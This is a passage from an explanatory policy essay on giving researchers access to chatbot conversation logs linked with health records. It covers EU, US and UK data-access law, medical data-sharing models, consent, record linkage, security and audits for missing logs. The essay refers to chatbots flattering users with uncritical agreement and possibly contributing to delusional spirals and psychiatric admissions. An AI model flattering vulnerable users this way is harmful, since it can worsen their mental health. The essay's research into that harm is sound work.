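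In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe one of the first applications. On the day the system opened, their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar asked for TikTok data about the 2024 Romanian presidential election. The Irish regulator rejected the application in February 2026 because it failed five of seven criteria. The team had not justified the period it wanted to study or shown that its security was good enough. It had also not proved that its members worked at universities, because the documents weren't in one of the regulator's official languages. Goanta and Iamnitchi now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure and involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

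A chatbot study would probably face even closer scrutiny because it would use intimate conversations rather than mostly public videos. The same Irish regulator would decide on the request, because OpenAI's European business is in Ireland. The regulator was already expecting many applications before ChatGPT's designation. In its 2025 survey, 103 researchers planned to submit a total of 602 requests within a year, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Year On*.

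The regulator has 80 working days to decide, so a team that applies in early January 2027 might wait until late April or longer. OpenAI could then ask for changes, propose mediation or try to challenge the request under Irish law, as Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* explains. If the request still stands, the company must provide the data under the Irish statute reproduced in the Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009). The European Commission has punished obstruction before. Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access* discusses its €40 million penalty against X for restricting researchers, although that case concerned public posts.

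Privacy rules could also leave researchers with less data to request. The European Data Protection Board says in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that collecting less personal data may help a service reduce systemic risks. This is reasonable advice, but a company could use it to justify deleting old conversations before anyone has studied them.

### California, the Federal Trade Commission and Britain

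California's SB 243 regulates companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. From July 2027, their operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services and what procedures they have for handling suicidal thoughts. The reports can't include personal information, so researchers can't link them to anyone's health. A rise in a company's referrals will also be hard to interpret, because it could mean that more users are in danger or that the company has got better at noticing them.

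The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, can demand much more. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer detailed questions even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent orders about companion chatbots to seven companies, including OpenAI, Character Technologies and Meta. It could use the same power to ask how many users each model version's classifiers flagged. But the answers go to the commission's staff, who have no hospital records to compare them with, and the law limits what confidential business information they can publish. The process can also take years. The commission began an earlier study of social media and video companies in December 2020 and released its report in September 2024.

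In Britain, a coroner investigating a child's death can ask Ofcom, the communications regulator, for help. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can order a service to provide information about the child's activity, and a 2025 law lets it require the service to preserve that information. This can connect a log to a death, but only for one child at a time, and the evidence goes to the coroner. As passed in 2023, the Act also did not cover some chatbots that neither search the web nor let users share content.

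The same 2025 law, the Data (Use and Access) Act, lets ministers create a system giving researchers access to data for studying online safety, but they haven't built one. Boutopoulou (2026) writes in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that ministers still have to settle the system's governance, funding and technical design. She was also lead author on a publicly funded taskforce's report, which recommends easier data donation now and an independent intermediary between companies and researchers later. *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026) announced the report in September. The taskforce studied social media, so someone would have to make the case for chatbots separately.

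| Rule | Transcripts | The same person over time | Later health |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Only if the chatbot works for a hospital or insurer | Yes, in medical records | Yes, with permission or a waiver |
| GDPR right to a copy | Yes, if the user asks | Yes, unless deleted | Yes, if the user also asks the hospital |
| European Health Data Space, from 2029 | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Possibly, for ChatGPT | Possibly | No |
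| California's SB 243 | No | No | No |
| FTC orders | For the FTC, not researchers | For the FTC, not researchers | No |
| UK researcher access | Not yet | Not yet | No |
| UK coroners | For a dead child, on services the Act covers | Yes, up to the death | The death itself |

### How other fields share sensitive records

Medicine has several institutions that give researchers access to sensitive records, and each would solve a different part of the problem.

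Between 2006 and 2010, UK Biobank recruited about 500,000 people aged 40 to 69, who gave blood samples and consented to having their health followed through their records. Researchers from any country can apply to use the data, and participants don't have to approve each study. A similar study of chatbot users would also ask participants to consent to the use of their conversation logs when they joined. UK Biobank's main weakness is that only about 5.5% of the people it invited joined, and they were unusually healthy. Participants in their early seventies died at roughly half the national rate. Researchers therefore can't use the group to measure how common an illness is, though comparisons between participants are often still valid. For years UK Biobank also let researchers download copies of the data, and it couldn't supervise how they used them. It now requires researchers to work on its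 own platform.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) monitors the safety of medicines through its Sentinel System. Insurers and health systems keep their records in a common format behind their own firewalls. A coordinating centre sends them all the same program, and they run it and return only summary results. This protects patients well, but it works because each insurer's records already show both who took a drug and who later went to hospital. OpenAI has the conversation logs and a hospital has the health records, so summary results from each wouldn't be enough for a linked study. Even for drugs, the FDA sometimes decides that Sentinel's data can't answer a question and orders the manufacturer to run a separate study.

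OpenAI has both the conversation logs and the medical records of people who have connected their records to ChatGPT. It could answer a Sentinel-style question about these users now if it agreed to run an outside researcher's analysis program.

OpenSAFELY, a system that researchers at Oxford and their partners built during the COVID-19 pandemic, covers the health records of most people in England. Researchers write their code using invented data, and the system runs it on family doctors' records where they are already stored. The system publishes a log of every run, and staff check the results before release. Its first big study covered 17 million adults and 10,926 deaths from COVID-19. Denmark similarly lets approved researchers analyse its registers in a secure environment that replaces personal identification numbers with codes.

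The main advantage of these systems over UK Biobank is that they include people who would never volunteer for research. But they don't contain chatbot conversations, so someone would have to add them. OpenAI doesn't ask Danish users for the personal numbers that would link their conversations to their health records. OpenSAFELY started quickly partly because the British government used emergency powers to permit research on the pandemic, and a government is unlikely to use such powers for a study of chatbot flattery.

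Technology companies have also worked directly with academics, with mixed results. In 2018 Facebook promised researchers a large dataset of the links its users shared, through a project called Social Science One. The main release took almost two years. In 2021 the company admitted that it had left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it couldn't detect. An Italian researcher had noticed the problem by comparing the dataset with figures Facebook had published elsewhere.

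The company, now called Meta, did better with its studies of the 2020 American election. The academics had the final say over what they published. Even so, the project's outside observer, Michael Wagner, called the arrangement "independence by permission", and critics later pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its news feed during one of the experiments. A chatbot study would need a dated list of every change to the models and safety filters, or researchers could mistake the effect of a new filter for a change in users' health.

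### Two proposals for chatbot data

The Center for Humane Technology knows of similar partnerships with AI companies and sees the same weaknesses in them. Researchers need personal contacts to get one, have to trust that the data are complete, and may hesitate to publish results that would annoy the company. In August 2026 the center proposed two routes to data access that would replace these one-off deals.

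On the first route, AI companies would build a shared system that lets researchers query and compare data from all of them. This would give by far the best sample. But the center wants to keep users anonymous and also link transcripts to information such as health scores. Those aims conflict unless somebody keeps a key that matches each anonymous log to a person. The center admits that this route depends entirely on the companies' willingness.

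The second route is data donation on a much larger scale, with better privacy tools and a simple way for users to hand over their logs. It doesn't depend on the companies, but donors may not be typical users. The center wants to pursue both routes, which seems right, partly because each can correct the other. For example, if companies published typical hours of use and rates of distress, researchers could see how much donors differ from other users.

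Moore and colleagues, the Stanford-led team that studied delusional spirals, make a narrower proposal. They want companies to put anonymised records of harmful events in secure repositories for researchers and public-health authorities, along with records of borderline cases, in which a user's behaviour was worrying but nobody reported harm. They also want companies to publish the results of safety studies, favourable or not. Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) describes these measures as part of treating chatbot behaviour as a public-health issue.

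Including the borderline cases is the best part of the idea. Without them, the repository would share the lawsuits' flaw of containing only conversations that ended badly. But the company's classifiers would decide what counted as borderline. They would miss a user like Nadia if her messages about colleagues looked like an ordinary office dispute, and the company wouldn't hear about her admission. The repository would be much more useful if it also included a random sample of ordinary users and if an outside body kept the key for later linking users to their health records.

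### Inviting people to a linked study

Suppose an independent health-data trust wants to know whether uncritical agreement from one popular chatbot raises the risk of psychiatric admission among American adults. The trust's access committee, made up of clinicians, statisticians and chatbot users, decides whether the study goes ahead. The company that runs the chatbot has no seat on the committee. Public or charitable money funds the study. If the company contributes, it pays a fixed sum in advance.

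An ethics board approves the consent form, which covers both the conversations and the health records. The trust draws a random sample of adult users, the company shows them the invitation, and each user decides whether to join. The study would need to screen 470,000 consenting users and then follow 9,400 of them, according to the earlier calculation for this outcome. If people accept at UK Biobank's rate, the company will have to invite about 8.5 million users, which is about 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users in late 2025.

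Users who accept won't be typical of everyone invited. The best remedy is for the company to report aggregate figures for those who joined and those who declined, such as age, hours of use and share of messages sent after midnight. Researchers can then give more weight to participants who resemble the decliners. This won't correct for differences that nobody measured, such as the suspicion that would probably make Nadia refuse by June.

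A more serious worry is that people, some of whom have nobody else to talk to, will stop confiding in chatbots once they know that researchers may read what they write. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) followed 18 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support, often because therapy cost too much or they didn't want to burden their friends. The participants kept using the chatbots despite concerns about their data. This suggests that a voluntary study wouldn't drive many people away, but the sample is tiny, and vague worry about how a company stores your chats is different from agreeing to let someone look up your hospital records.

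The company can test whether the invitations make users less likely to mention distress, because the trust chose whom to invite at random. If invited users start to mention it less often than uninvited ones, the ethics board should pause the invitations. This comparison would not detect a drop that affected both groups equally, which a newspaper headline about the study could cause.

### People who cannot consent

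Researchers usually need a parent's permission to study a child, along with the child's own agreement. Teenagers sometimes write to chatbots about their parents, so asking for permission could expose a child who is being abused or who hasn't told the family they are gay. An American ethics board can waive parental permission if requiring it wouldn't protect the child, but it would probably be reluctant to do so for a study in which researchers read private conversations and search medical files.

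Alternatively, the company could wait until users turn 18 and then ask whether they want to contribute their earlier conversations. They would be able to decide for themselves as adults, and many would have several years of logs. But the company might have deleted the logs by then, the findings would come years after parents and regulators needed them, and the study would exclude anyone who died before turning 18.

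Researchers can use the consent form to ask adults whether their records may still be used if they die during the study. People who died before anyone invited them are harder to include. Researchers can obtain their health records, because American rules on human research protect only the living and HIPAA doesn't prevent access. If the Stored Communications Act applies, using the conversations may require permission from the estate's representative, and families may disagree about whether to give it. The dead person might have strongly objected, and living people named in the chats have their own interests. An ethics board can weigh these interests, but it can't find out what the dead person would have wanted.

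### Matching, scoring and security

Once users have agreed, a separate linkage agency receives their names, birth dates and contact details from the company and the participating hospitals. The agency gets no conversations or diagnoses, and the company never learns which users have been in hospital. The agency decides which records belong to the same person, using a matching threshold that the researchers published beforehand, and gives each matched pair a study number.

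A scoring team that doesn't work for the company writes the questions that an AI rater will answer about each reply. The company runs the rater on its own servers, as insurers run Sentinel's programs. Running it for 470,000 participants would cost about $85,000 at the Clio-based rate worked out earlier. The scores then determine which 9,400 people the study will follow. Only their transcripts move from the company's servers to the secure environment, where clinicians check a sample of the ratings.

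A leak of even 9,400 transcripts linked to medical records would do serious harm. A hacker stole the therapy notes of about 33,000 patients of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, and in 2020 patients began receiving demands for money to keep their notes private. The trust can reduce the danger by storing names, transcripts and diagnoses separately, giving most analysts scores instead of text, and deleting its copies of the transcripts on a fixed date. The operator of the secure environment decides who can log in and can cut off anyone who breaks the rules.

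Those precautions make a breach less likely and less damaging, but they can't rule one out. Removing names would give limited protection if someone stole the transcripts. The trust should explain this plainly in the consent form, because it couldn't make leaked conversations private again or compensate someone whose colleague had read theirs.

### Analysis and publication

The researchers write their code using invented data, as researchers do with OpenSAFELY, and the operator runs it on the real records. The operator runs the preregistered analysis first, and anyone will be able to confirm this in the public log.

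Two output checkers who work for the operator then decide which results to release. They look for small groups and for results that could reveal something about a person when combined. Suppose one table counts 212 admissions among all participants and a later one counts 211 among participants who don't work in insurance. Subtracting the second from the first shows that one insurance worker went into hospital. A colleague who knows Nadia joined the study and remembers her two weeks away could easily guess who it was. The checkers would hold back the second table or round both figures.

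The researchers decide what to publish. Under the contract, the company sees the paper 30 days before publication and can point out factual errors and privacy risks. The access committee settles any disagreement. The researchers publish on schedule even if they find no effect or find that the chatbot helped, and the company can publish a reply.

A company's lawyers may advise against giving researchers access, because if the study finds harm, families will cite it in court and the company will have trouble claiming that it didn't know about the risk. American researchers can partly reassure the company with a Certificate of Confidentiality, which generally bars them from giving participants' identifiable data to a court, so plaintiffs' lawyers couldn't get that evidence from them. But the certificate doesn't cover the company's own copies of the logs or the published findings, which are probably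 what the company's lawyers fear most.

Legislators could go further and bar the results from being used against companies that cooperate. Bereaved families would object, with good reason, if that kept relevant evidence out of their cases. Without such protection, the companies most likely to volunteer are those that expect a favorable result, so a reassuring study of one company's chatbot would be weak evidence about its rivals' chatbots. A legal duty to take part would therefore produce better evidence than voluntary agreements.

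### Checking for missing logs

The researchers also need to know that the company supplied all the data. The company might leave out conversations deliberately, but a mistake like Facebook's would be just as damaging. The trust therefore appoints an auditor to decide whether the data are complete enough to use.

The auditor can open accounts in the names of invented users and hold scripted conversations, some of them about suicide or conspiracies. The company knows that such accounts exist but not which ones they are. If its system loses a share q of these conversations at random, the chance that all n of them arrive safely is

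(1 − q)ⁿ.

If 1% of conversations go missing, the chance that all 300 test conversations arrive is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if all 300 do arrive, the auditor can be fairly confident that the company is losing fewer than 1% of conversations like them. The test scripts should include the cases most likely to disappear, such as chats that trigger a safety filter or end with the company closing the account, because a general test could pass even if all of those went missing.

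The company might recognise the invented users, since real people rarely start discussing conspiracies as soon as they open an account. As a second check, the auditor asks a few hundred real participants for their own exports and compares them, message by message, with what the company sent. This would catch most gaps, but not conversations that users had deleted before exporting. To cover those, the company can give the auditor a daily count of each participant's messages from the day they join. If Nadia sent 140 messages on a night in May and the researchers receive 20, the auditor will know that 120 are missing, even if nobody can recover them.

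The auditor publishes the share of missing messages for each model version and for participants who did and didn't go into hospital, because a difference in that share between groups would bias the result. If messages are missing and the company volunteered to take part, the trust can do little more than stop the study and explain why. If the company was supplying the data under the Digital Services Act, the Commission could fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.
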